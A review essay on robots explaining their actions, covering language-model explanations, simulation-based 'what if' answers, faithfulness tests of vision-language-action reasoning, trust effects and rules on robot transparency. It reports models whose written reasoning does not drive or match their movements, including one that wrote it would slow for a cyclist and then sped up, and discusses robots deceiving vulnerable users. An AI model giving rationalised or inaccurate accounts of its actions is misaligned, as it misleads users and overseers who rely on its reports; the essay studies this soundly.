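Users rarely phrase questions as formal queries, but a large language model can handle whatever wording they choose. So researchers have recently given language models information about the robot and had them write the answer.

*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for a farmer working alongside a robot. When the farmer asks "What is your next action and why?", a program sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the policy the planner produced, and the files that define the planning problem. GPT-4o's reply goes directly to the farmer.

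*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) tested other designs on a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant. The prompt includes relevant descriptions of what the robot can do and what it has been doing for the past five minutes. In one design, a model uses this information to write an explanation, and a second model adapts it to what the user already knows.

Given the log of the stop, a language model might write, "Someone is standing in the doorway, so I'm waiting for him to move." A few words in the prompt are enough to change the level of detail. In a more detailed answer, the model might add the distance, the narrow gap and the time the robot stopped. The user can also prompt the model with follow-up questions.

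But the model can also produce a fluent answer when the information it needs is missing. Suppose a fault deleted the entries for 21:00:44 and 21:00:45. The model might infer from the remaining entries that the robot slowed down to avoid spilling the water. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without relevant logs may simply make up the answer. The same could happen if the woman asks ten minutes later and the prompt includes only the last five minutes of the log.

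A complete log reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Love and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a language model's explanation will match the behaviour tree's logic. They also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The researchers recorded 18 runs in which a person and a robot inspected 12 cases for solid-state drives and sorted out the damaged ones. They extracted properties of each run, such as how many times the robot was unsure about a case. A program retrieved the relevant facts as short narratives, and the language model reworded these into natural-sounding explanations. The researchers chose a model that fits on a single graphics processor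 because they hope to run the system while the robot is working.

In the doorway case, the retrieval step would give the model only the facts that an object was 0.41 metres away and that the gap was too narrow. The model could still word these facts badly, but it would have fewer chances to choose the wrong cause. The hard part would then be retrieving the right facts for the question.

### "What would you do if I fell down?"

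Wachowiak and colleagues collected 77 "what if" questions, and a robot often can't answer them from its log. If the woman has never fallen while the robot was there, the log has no record of what the robot does when she falls.

One way for a robot to answer is to use a simulator of itself and its surroundings, as Winfield described in work published in 2018. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible next action and compares the predicted results. In the doorway, it might predict that driving on would hit the visitor, going round would hit the door frame and waiting would hit nothing. It can then use these predictions to explain why it stopped, either briefly ("I stopped because I would have hit someone") or in detail, by listing all three.

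To answer a "what if" question, the program copies the robot's current situation into the simulator and adds the event, here a woman lying on the bedroom floor. It then runs the robot's actual controller on simulated sensor readings and describes what happens. The short answer might be "I would stop half a metre from you and wait." If the controller has no function for calling help, a more detailed answer should add "I would not call anyone." The woman needs to know this most of all, but a program that describes only what the robot does in the simulation would leave it out.

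The simulation will mislead her if the simulated sensors work better than the real ones. A scanner mounted 20 centimetres above the floor may miss an arm lying flat on the carpet, but a simple simulator may report every part of her body. The robot then says it will stop when it might actually drive over her hand.

Small errors also grow with time. If the simulated heading is wrong by one degree, the simulated robot will be almost 9 centimetres off course after five metres. In a tight doorway, that can determine whether it gets through. Simulated camera images will also differ from real ones, and a learned policy may react to the difference. The simulator must also predict what people will do. For example, the visitor might rush to help her and block the robot's path.

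Her question also doesn't specify whether she falls by the bed or behind the door, in daylight or in the dark. A program could simulate 100 different falls and report how often the robot stopped in time, which would be more informative than a single run. The answer "I would probably stop, but I might not notice you behind the door" is less reassuring, but she could use it to take precautions.

A program can answer some "what if" questions without a physical simulation. For example, to find out what the robot would do if its user forgot her medicine, the program can read the controller's rule for reminders or run the reminder software with the clock set forward.

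### When people want an explanation, and how long it should be

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to robot errors. The participants rated possible responses from the robot, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why it had acted as it did. Explaining why was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses were useful in far fewer situations. The exception for successful behaviour helps explain the low importance ratings for why-questions in the team's later study, where most participants were watching robots succeed.

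In an experiment in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), online participants watched a robot called Baxter fail to hand over a cup that, unknown to them, was slightly out of its reach. The six versions differed in how the robot tried and whether it shook its head. In all six, people thought the robot should explain, and they wanted to know above all why it had failed. Shaking its head without an explanation only confused them.

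Surprise is also a good predictor of whether someone wants an explanation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that someone wanted one by 3.3. If the chance was 50% at one level of surprise, it would be about 77% at the next.

Based on this, Wang and colleagues designed a robot that volunteers explanations. It keeps a list of the action sequences a user expects. If its next action would create a sequence that isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds the sequence, so that it doesn't repeat itself. This could go wrong in the doorway, because explaining one stop puts "drive, then stop" on the list. If a smeared scanner causes the next stop, the robot won't explain it, although the cause is new. A safer design would list each action together with its cause.

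The timing of an explanation also matters. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) cites a study of automated vehicles that compared no explanation with explanations given seven seconds before an action, one second before it, and seven seconds after it. Earlier explanations led to better understanding. The care robot could explain itself early if its scanner detects the visitor from the other end of the hall, but not if he steps out in front of it. For failures that a robot can foresee, Love and colleagues describe a behaviour tree with extra nodes that check its assumptions. When an assumption no longer holds, the robot can explain the problem before the task fails. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared such early explanations with explanations given after a failure.

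People in the survey by Wang and colleagues preferred explanations that gave only the key circumstances. Adding a redundant action lowered the average rating from 4.38 to 4.06. Explanations that listed many of the robot's current beliefs averaged 3.88, and those that listed many of its intentions averaged 3.34. Only naming an action scored 1.53, so a shorter answer isn't always better. These are ratings of written examples and don't show which explanation would have helped people predict what the robot did next. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which context and recent actions helped people understand robot failures, so someone who has to fix the problem may need a longer answer than someone who is only curious.

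Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019), separate three aspects of an explanation's detail: how abstract its terms are, how specific it is, and how many words it uses. A robot can therefore give the woman a longer answer without switching to scanner readings. It can add what it was doing before it stopped and still use the terms "someone" and "the doorway".

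The right starting point also depends on the person. In the 2025 study by Wachowiak and colleagues, 23.3% of the questions from people with little experience of robots were about details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% for more experienced people. Han and colleagues cite a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which adults were more likely than children to prefer explanations based on goals to ones based on beliefs.

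"Someone is in the doorway, so I'm waiting for him to move" is probably enough for the woman in bed at first. If she then asks why the robot doesn't go round him, she has supplied the foil herself, and the robot can tell her about the gap.

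## How to tell whether the robot's answer is true

Suppose the care robot tells the woman in bed, "Someone is in the doorway, so I'm waiting for him to move." She can call out to the visitor to check that he is there, but even if he answers from the doorway, the robot may have stopped for another reason. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the action. She can't tell whether the robot's explanation is faithful from the sentence alone, because a lucky guess and a faithful report can use the same words.

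### Four ways an answer can fail

The robot's answer may be false, as when it mistakes a coat on a hook for a person. We would call a human who made the same mistake honest, since he said what he believed. But the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe does not count false information as honest, so the robot's answer would not meet it, although "My scanner has detected something 41 centimetres away" would.

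A true answer can still mislead. Suppose the robot stops because a wheel jams while the visitor is standing in front of it. If the robot says "There is a visitor in the doorway", the statement is true, but the woman will take it as the reason for the stop. The draft rules out deceptive information, but Winfield and colleagues don't say whether a statement can be deceptive when nobody meant to mislead. A speech program that always mentions the nearest person has no intentions, yet it misleads the woman. An assessor who wants to protect her should judge an answer by whether it misleads her.

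A *rationalisation* is a plausible explanation that a program composes without reference to what caused the action, though it may happen to be right. Suppose a language model is given only a video of the stop and writes, "I stopped because someone was in the way." If the visitor did cause the stop, the sentence is true, and an assessor who checks it will find no error. But the model will write the same sentence when a smeared scanner stops the robot near a visitor, because the video looks the same. To catch this failure, the assessor has to examine how the robot produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

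The robot may also sound more certain than its records justify. Suppose the records fit two causes equally well, the visitor and a dropped network connection, and the speech program states one as fact. The statement may be true, but it implies a certainty that the records don't support. The draft's honesty requirement rules out such an answer only if it covers what an answer implies as well as what it states. The robot's confidence is easier to check if it gives a number. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right.

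### When words and movements come from different places

All four failures are fairly easy to prevent in a robot with a reactive plan. The rule that stops the wheels is an entry in the program, and the speech program can read it too, so changing the rule changes both the movement and the explanation. The explanation can still be wrong because of a bad sensor, a badly worded template or a safety program that overrides the plan, but an engineer can check for each of these.

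A learned policy has no such entry to read. To make the robot talk, the maker may add a separate language model that processes the scene and generates a reason for the movement. The scene influences both the words and the movement, so they will usually agree even if neither affects the other. When they disagree, nothing in the design corrects the words.

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately built a language layer of this kind for a program that played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They defined AI rationalisation as explaining a system's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They recorded people thinking aloud while playing, then trained a translation network to turn the program's game states and actions into sentences like the players' own. In their experiments, people found these rationalisations more satisfying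 than other kinds of explanation.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) lists what such a network receives: the state of the game, the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left. None of these records how the program chose the action. If a quirk of the program's training made the frog jump left, the network would still write what a human player might have said, perhaps that a car was coming. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the output a "rationale", but someone who hears only the fluent sentence gets no such warning.

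### Robots that write out their reasoning first

In a newer approach called *embodied chain-of-thought*, a vision-language-action model writes a short text about its plan, its current subtask and the objects it sees before it outputs the movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train such a model. The model bases each piece of output partly on what it has already written, so the text can influence the movement, unlike a rationalisation written afterwards.

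Existing robot recordings contain images and movements but no reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues used other trained models to extract features from the recordings and assemble them into reasoning chains. They then trained a robot's policy to predict each chain followed by the recorded movement. The person who steered the arm during the recording may have had different reasons from those in the chain. The policy therefore learns to write text that fits a movement, and may or may not learn to use that text when it moves.

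Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) also writes out its reasoning in ordinary language between movements, which the company says makes the robot easier to interpret. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on whether such text drives the movement used other models.

Training on written reasoning can improve a robot's performance even if the robot writes no reasoning at run time. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, compared several ways of using written reasoning in 121,500 simulated trials and 444 trials on real robots. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, a policy that wrote out its reasoning succeeded in 90.8% of trials. Another policy, which saw reasoning in only some of its training examples and wrote none at run time, succeeded in 89.4%.

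The researchers also gave a model meaningless filler in place of reasoning, to test whether the extra computation alone would help. The filler lowered success by 3.8 points on average. They conclude that learning to write meaningful reasoning improves the model's internal representation of the scene. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that the text helps when it shapes those representations.

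Writing the text at run time did help on a more varied set of tasks with a real robot. Without it, one of the policies picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 90 simulated tasks were so uniform that the model could absorb the reasoning during training.

These results measure whether the text is useful, not whether it is true. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy selects its action. Text could raise a robot's success rate and still give the wrong reason for a particular stop. Makers also have a reason to leave the text out, because the policy that wrote it chose only about one movement per second, compared with at least 3.5 for a standard model.

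### Three tests and 100 replays

The simplest test is to compare the answer with the log. If the robot says it stopped for the visitor and the log shows a wheel fault, the answer is false. If the robot uses a reactive plan, a match is strong evidence that the answer is true, because the log records the rule that fired. If it uses a learned policy, the log may contain only images and motor commands, so a match shows that the visitor was there and the wheels stopped, but not that one caused the other. The size of the sample also matters. An assessor who checks 100 answers and finds none false can be about 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 3%.

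A stronger test removes the stated cause. An engineer erases the visitor from the recorded camera images, runs the policy on the edited images and checks whether it still commands a stop. If the robot writes its reasoning before acting, she can also keep the original images and edit the reasoning, replacing "someone is in the doorway, so wait" with "the doorway is clear, so drive on".

Suppose she replays the original recording 100 times. Many learned policies use random numbers when they generate a movement, so the result can vary. If the policy uses none, she can shift the images slightly each time. The robot stops in 96 of the 100 replays. With the visitor erased, it stops in 8 of 100. The difference is 88 percentage points, and its margin of error at 95% confidence is:

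$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100}+\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.066$$

The visitor's presence in the images therefore raises the chance of a stop by roughly 81 to 95 percentage points. The table shows what different combinations of results would mean, compared with the original 96 stops.

| Stops with visitor erased | Stops with text reversed | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | The visitor caused the stop, and the policy acted on what it had written |
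| 8 | 93 | The visitor caused the stop, but the text played little part, so the answer is a rationalisation that happens to be right |
| 94 | 10 | The policy acts on its text, but it would have decided to wait without the visitor |
| 94 | 93 | Something else stopped the robot, or the visitor was one of several sufficient causes |

In the last row, if a chair was also in the way, the engineer has to erase both obstacles. Love and colleagues similarly try combinations of changes to behaviour trees.

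She also needs controls, because the policy may react to the editing itself rather than to what she edited. The number of stops should stay near 96 when she erases a picture from the wall, or when she rewords the text without changing its meaning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions with driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had five people rate three tools for erasing objects and chose the one that best removed shadows and reflections along with the objects. They discarded a scene if, for example, the red glare of an erased car's tail lights remained.

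*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a variant that cuts the model's reasoning short instead of editing it. The researchers force the model to output a movement after only part of its reasoning, then measure how far that movement is from the one it would have made after finishing the text. A large difference means that the rest of the text mattered. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, which suggests that it could already produce much the same movement without the text. The researchers attribute this to having built the model from an older one that never needed reasoning.

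Foutter and colleagues give the strictest definition of what the altered-text test looks for. Let *a* be the action, *o* what the robot observes and *z* its reasoning. In simplified form, a policy is *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting the reasoning with *z′* gives:

$$P(a \mid do(z=z'),\, o) = P(a \mid z')$$

The *do* means that the researcher imposes *z′* instead of waiting for the model to write it. Once the text is fixed, what the robot sees must have no further influence on the action. Taken literally, this condition is too strict for a physical robot, which needs its camera to steer round the door frame after it has decided to go through. For the woman's question, a weaker condition would be enough: the text determines whether the robot goes or waits, while the details can still depend on the camera.

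A robot can fail even the weaker condition by behaving safely. If someone changes the text to "the doorway is clear" while a person is standing there, a safe robot should ignore the text and stop, and so fail the test. The result would still be informative, since text that the robot can ignore is an unreliable record of why it stopped.

### What happened when researchers changed the text

Most work so far has studied driving models. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the decision in a model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another driving scene. The model still scored just over 92, in tests against recorded drives and in tests where its own driving changed what it saw next. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that the model plans largely independently of its reasoning.

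Manalu and colleagues measured how far such edits moved the planned path in four models. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and, for scale, compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the car's direction, left or right, matched its unedited text. The table gives the results when another language model rewrote the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two sets of scenes.

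| Model | Shift in path after the decision was reversed, as a share of the shift after blanking the cameras | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | About 0% | Too few scenes |
| AutoVLA, first set | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, second set | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA seems to fit the second row of the replay table. Its text described the direction correctly more than nine times in ten on the first set of scenes, but reversing its meaning had relatively little effect on the car's movement. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols had more effect. A passenger who read the text would find it accurate and might wrongly conclude that the car was acting on it.

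ORION's design helps explain its result, because the path planner receives a numerical summary from the language model and never the text itself. An assessor could learn from a diagram of such a system that editing the text may be unable to change how the robot moves.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models showed the opposite pattern. Edits to the text moved the car more, but the unedited text matched the car's direction only about half the time, which is about what chance would give. The measurement may explain part of this mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues took the direction from where the path ended, and a car that steers right around a parked lorry on a left-hand bend may still finish on the left. But that can hardly explain why the paths for "left" and "right" ended a median of one centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA on the first set.

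Even a shift in the table that is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras can be enough to put a car in the wrong place, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. On average, reversing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about two metres more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo 1.5 does seem to act on what it writes about braking. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect when the driving model's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards a correct version as it was being written. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this steering increased the number of statements about slowing or stopping from 2,701 to 6,066. The total speed lost after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, and the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. A model's text may therefore be a fair guide to some kinds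 of decision but not others, so an assessor has to test each kind separately.

The same method gave a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm. Karnik and colleagues raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed about as many tasks as before (78.3%, compared with 78.9%). When the original text included a statement that the gripper would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1%.

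A motionless gripper can be consistent with the text. The model writes new reasoning before every ten movements, so "pick up the cream cheese" may appear well before the gripper reaches the cheese. Doing the opposite of what the text says is harder to explain. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

In a further test, Karnik and colleagues replaced the arm's reasoning text in 100 simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning. It also succeeded in 91 when the researchers reversed the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release". With only 100 tasks, the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points in either direction. But if the arm had consistently followed the reversed instructions, it should have failed far more often.

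*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) appears to contradict this. The researchers corrupted a policy's instruction by swapping the objects it named, and the policy's success rate fell. When they gave the policy the reasoning it would have written with the right instruction, its success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. They had registered this test in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result afterwards. According to Karnik and colleagues, the policy was again DeepThinkVLA.

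Both findings can be true. In the experiment with the corrupted instruction, only the text identified the right object. In the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was correct, so the policy could still fetch the right object despite a bad sentence in the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* also found that corrupting the text did the most damage where language alone determined the goal. A care robot's text may therefore affect which medicine it picks up but not when it stops in a doorway, where the camera image is enough.

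### What happened when researchers changed the scene

A model's text can depend on the scene and still misdescribe the movement. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that three of the driving models had given as reasons, then ran the models again. The new text no longer mentioned those objects, so it did depend on what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. In one example with Alpamayo-1.5, the text changed after the edit while the path stayed about the same.

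Foutter and colleagues tried the reverse and added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. Their own model, which they had trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent, changed its text appropriately in 18.2% of scenes and its path in 31.8%. Its text and path both responded and matched each other in only 7.6%. Alpamayo 1.5 achieved this in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes, which is too small to show which model is better. All the models did badly, though an image generator had drawn the hazards and none of the models had seen such images in training.

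Another model in that test wrote that it needed to slow down for the cyclist, but then sped up. If it had been a robot in a hallway, the woman would have heard a sensible reason for an action the robot was not taking.

### Making the movement match the words

If a robot's words and movements disagree, a designer can try to change the movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their robot policy often wrote a correct plan and then did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese after writing that it needed the soup. Their system generates up to ten possible movements for each step of the plan and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o then compares the results with the written plan, and the robot carries out the first movement that matches.

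The method improved success by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar tasks. The text also helps cause the movement, because GPT-4o uses it to choose which movement the robot makes. But the robot needs a simulator good enough to predict what each movement will do, and it can only choose among the movements its policy proposes. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, although the method still beat the alternatives.

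Designers can also train the model to be consistent. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check a driving model's output for five kinds of consistency, such as whether the text fits the scene and whether the path carries out the stated decision. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the driving model's outputs for about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The share that passed all five checks rose from 27.7% before this training to 61.4% after it.

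Such text can convince someone who isn't watching the car, partly because the justification and the decision usually fit together. Before the training, the model's stated decision followed from its stated justification in 95.1% of cases, but its path carried out that decision in only 60.1%.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy must pass these checks, but an unfaithful policy can pass them too. It may choose its path from the images alone and learn to write text that fits the path. A maker that trains for consistency could therefore produce better rationalisations, which would be harder to detect by comparing the robot's words with its movements. To test faithfulness, an assessor would still have to alter the text or erase the stated cause.

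### What explanations do to trust

People may trust a robot before it explains anything. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in. The emergency may have made people more willing to follow any guidance, so the result may not apply to everyday use at home.

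Explanations can raise trust further. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles and explained its actions to people in different ways. Live displays of the robot's internal state increased trust more than a summary in words. The kinds of explanation that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles. A maker that chooses explanations by how much they raise trust may therefore leave out what matters most to the robot's performance.

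Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the difficulties they faced in drafting the standard. They cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a machine-learning model made data scientists over-confident in the model, so expertise does not always prevent the problem. Winfield and colleagues add that explanations may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is accurate. Their risk assessment for a fictional robot teddy bear lists over-trust by both the parents and the child.

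None of these studies shows whether false explanations raise trust as much as true ones, because none compared true and false explanations of the same action. The Frogger experiments come closest. People preferred sentences that a network had composed without any record of how the program chose its moves, so their satisfaction can't have depended on whether the sentences gave the real reasons. In the user study cited by Love and colleagues, templates did better than a language model. This may suggest that true explanations raise trust more, but people may have reacted to the style of writing.

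A direct experiment would show everyone the same stop in the doorway. Half would hear the true cause, "My scanner is dirty", and half would hear "I am letting someone pass" while a visitor stood nearby. The researchers would then ask how much people trusted the robot and what they expected it to do once the visitor had gone. People who heard the false explanation would probably trust the robot more, because the true one reports a fault, and predict its behaviour less accurately. Someone who learns that the robot's scanner is dirty *should* trust the robot less until the scanner is clean.

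## Telling people that it is a machine and who controls it

A robot's true answer to "Why did you stop?" can still mislead someone who is mistaken about who or what is answering. A child may take it as a friend's reply, and a visitor may assume that a program stopped the robot when a remote human operator did. The UK's Principles of Robotics and Toby Walsh's "Turing Red Flag" law are both meant to keep people from mistaking machines for something else, but neither clearly requires a robot to reveal that a person is operating it.

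### Two rules against passing for something else

In September 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a meeting where participants drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) gives each principle in a semi-legal version and a plainer one. Under the semi-legal version of principle four, designers should not make robots deceptive "to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent". Under the plainer version, "the illusion of emotions and intent" should not be used to exploit such users.

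The group was thinking of robot toys. Once someone is attached to a toy, its maker could claim that it has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics unanimously saw the greatest moral hazard in the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them, which companies and governments could use to manipulate people.

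Under principle four, a robot may seem intelligent as long as anyone who owns or meets it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. The group found this the hardest rule to word and left open how to put it into practice, though it suggested a visible bar code or a public database. Under principle five, people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. An online licence could serve both principles by letting the visitor in the doorway look up the care robot's owner, maker and functions in one place.

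Walsh (2015) took the idea for *Turing's Red Flag* from an 1865 British law that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. He concedes that the law restricted vehicles more than safety required, but he thinks the public deserves a warning until it has adjusted to a new technology. He proposes that a machine should be unmistakably a machine by design and should identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. The draft of IEEE 7001 made these two requirements its first level for bystanders.

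Walsh's law would apply even when nobody is vulnerable and a robot passing for human does no harm. Walsh accepts that this has a drawback, since such robots might make better companions for elderly people.

A robot vacuum cleaner meets the design requirement by looking like a machine, but Walsh's law, taken literally, would also require it to identify itself to everyone it interacts with, including other robots. Winfield and colleagues' specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner is less strict. An obviously mechanical design is enough for level 1 if lights and sounds indicate what the robot is doing. Their robot teddy bear announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep. A friend who picks up the bear ten minutes later hears no announcement, even though her interaction with it has just begun.

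A mechanical body does less to satisfy principle four. When Walsh let some students play with Aibo, a robot dog, they soon thought it had emotions and feelings. They could believe Aibo was happy without mistaking it for a real dog. A label reading "robot" would not have corrected that illusion, which the plainer version of principle four covers if someone exploits it.

Labels can also encourage mistaken predictions. Walsh suggests that a driver in fog could follow a labelled autonomous car more closely, because its radar can detect whether the road is clear. That is safe only if every car with the label has working radar.

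### Does a friendly robot deceive people?

Paro, a furry robot seal, comforts people with dementia. Sorell and Draper argued in 2017 that using it involves no deception, because deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally. Paro's makers did not intend anyone to believe that it was a real seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that we should look at the person deceived. A viceroy butterfly fools birds by resembling the inedible monarch, without intending to. Some carers give toy dolls to people with dementia, many of whom come to believe that the doll is a real baby and may even give up their bed for it. A woman who believes that her care robot loves her has likewise been deceived, whatever its maker intended.

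The Sharkeys object only to deceptions that do harm, and they accept evidence that Paro improves people's well-being. They worry that the woman might neglect her friends for the robot, or that her family might visit less because she seems to have company. She might also confide in it without knowing who will receive the information. If people believe that a robot understands the world, they may give it work it can't do. For example, a robot left in charge of a child would have to distinguish between a child picking up scissors for a craft project and a child about to put them in a toaster.

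Their evidence on children is weaker, as they acknowledge, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers replace a child's human company with robots. They rely partly on studies of Romanian orphanages and of monkeys raised with artificial mothers. Those studies show the damage done by a lack of care, but most children with a robot would still have their parents.

In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares such illusions to stage magic. As the Sharkeys summarise his view, designers and users create the performance together, and the users may know that it is a trick. The Sharkeys reply that very young children and older people with cognitive limitations are less likely to know this.

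Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, goes further and argues that a robot's affection is usually not deceptive. His partner has no access to his mind, he reasons, so she has to judge whether he loves her by his behaviour. He thinks we should apply the same standard to robots. If a robot consistently does everything we expect of a friend, we are justified in treating the friendship as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and it leaves open what feelings are.

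In reply to the objection that a robot has no brain, Danaher doubts that the brain should outweigh behaviour. He gives the case of a person who lacks much of the usual brain tissue but behaves like anyone else. We would not dismiss her feelings after seeing a scan. If a robot shows affection but does only some of what a friend would do, he calls its affection incomplete rather than false.

But people can learn things about a robot that Danaher's partner can't learn about him. Suppose an engineer reads the care robot's program and finds that the robot says "I missed you" whenever its battery passes 90%. She would then know that the words have nothing to do with the woman's absence. Danaher could reply that longer observation would also expose this, because the robot would say the same to strangers. An alert adult might notice, but a five-year-old or someone with dementia probably would not.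 The Sharkeys' argument is therefore strongest for users like these, who can't test the robot's behaviour, and Danaher's is strongest for users who can.

Both sides object to concealment. Danaher considers it a betrayal if a robot that acts as a friend turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording, because friendship brings duties of loyalty. The Sharkeys want companies to be open about sharing what a robot records, and they want laws against using a companion robot's data to sell things to its user. They would also ban robots from sensitive uses, such as caring for young children, unless the maker could show that the robots were beneficial.

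Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2011 that the law should require robots to continually remind users that a robot is a machine without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that this would stop users from becoming attached, and fear that the reminders could spoil the comfort a robot pet gives.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

*Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) tested something similar with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half the children about abilities the robot lacked, such as intelligence, self-consciousness and emotions. After the story, for example, she explained that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. She told the other children unrelated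 facts, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to both groups.

Afterwards, the children answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Told what the robot lacks | Told unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| How alive the robot seemed | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Human-like qualities, first scale | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Human-like qualities, second scale | 2.22 | 3.53 |
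| Similarity to the child | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Sense of being with someone | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant. The largest was on the first scale of human-like qualities. The questions on that scale closely matched the explanations, so part of the difference may be due to children repeating what they had just heard. The researchers included the second scale to check for this, and the difference there was still large.

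The children therefore changed their minds about what the robot was but felt about as close to it as before. That seems to support the Sharkeys, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a drop in closeness of almost 0.4 points. *Transparent robots* (2023) describes a follow-up with 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which both closeness and trust fell. This time the robot itself provided the information and also acknowledged that it was a machine, so the study was not an exact replication. In 2020 the researchers had avoided having the robot describe itself, because a robot that describes its own limits may seem self-aware.

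*Anthropomorphizing Technology* suggests that adults may misread such answers. Children who grow up with talking machines may not think of speech as specifically human, so their idea of a machine may differ from the researchers'. Neither experiment shows what happens after months with a robot at home.

Lower trust is not always an improvement. The trust questions were about the robot's honesty and goodwill, and the robot had behaved identically with both groups. A child who trusts the robot less may keep secrets from it, which is useful if it records conversations, but may also ignore its warnings.

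### When a person is steering

In the 2020 experiment, a research assistant controlled Nao from a distance, out of the child's direct line of sight where possible. The experimenter asked the children not to distract the assistant from her work, but didn't say what the work was. Even the children who heard 14 explanations about the robot learned only later that it wasn't working on its own.

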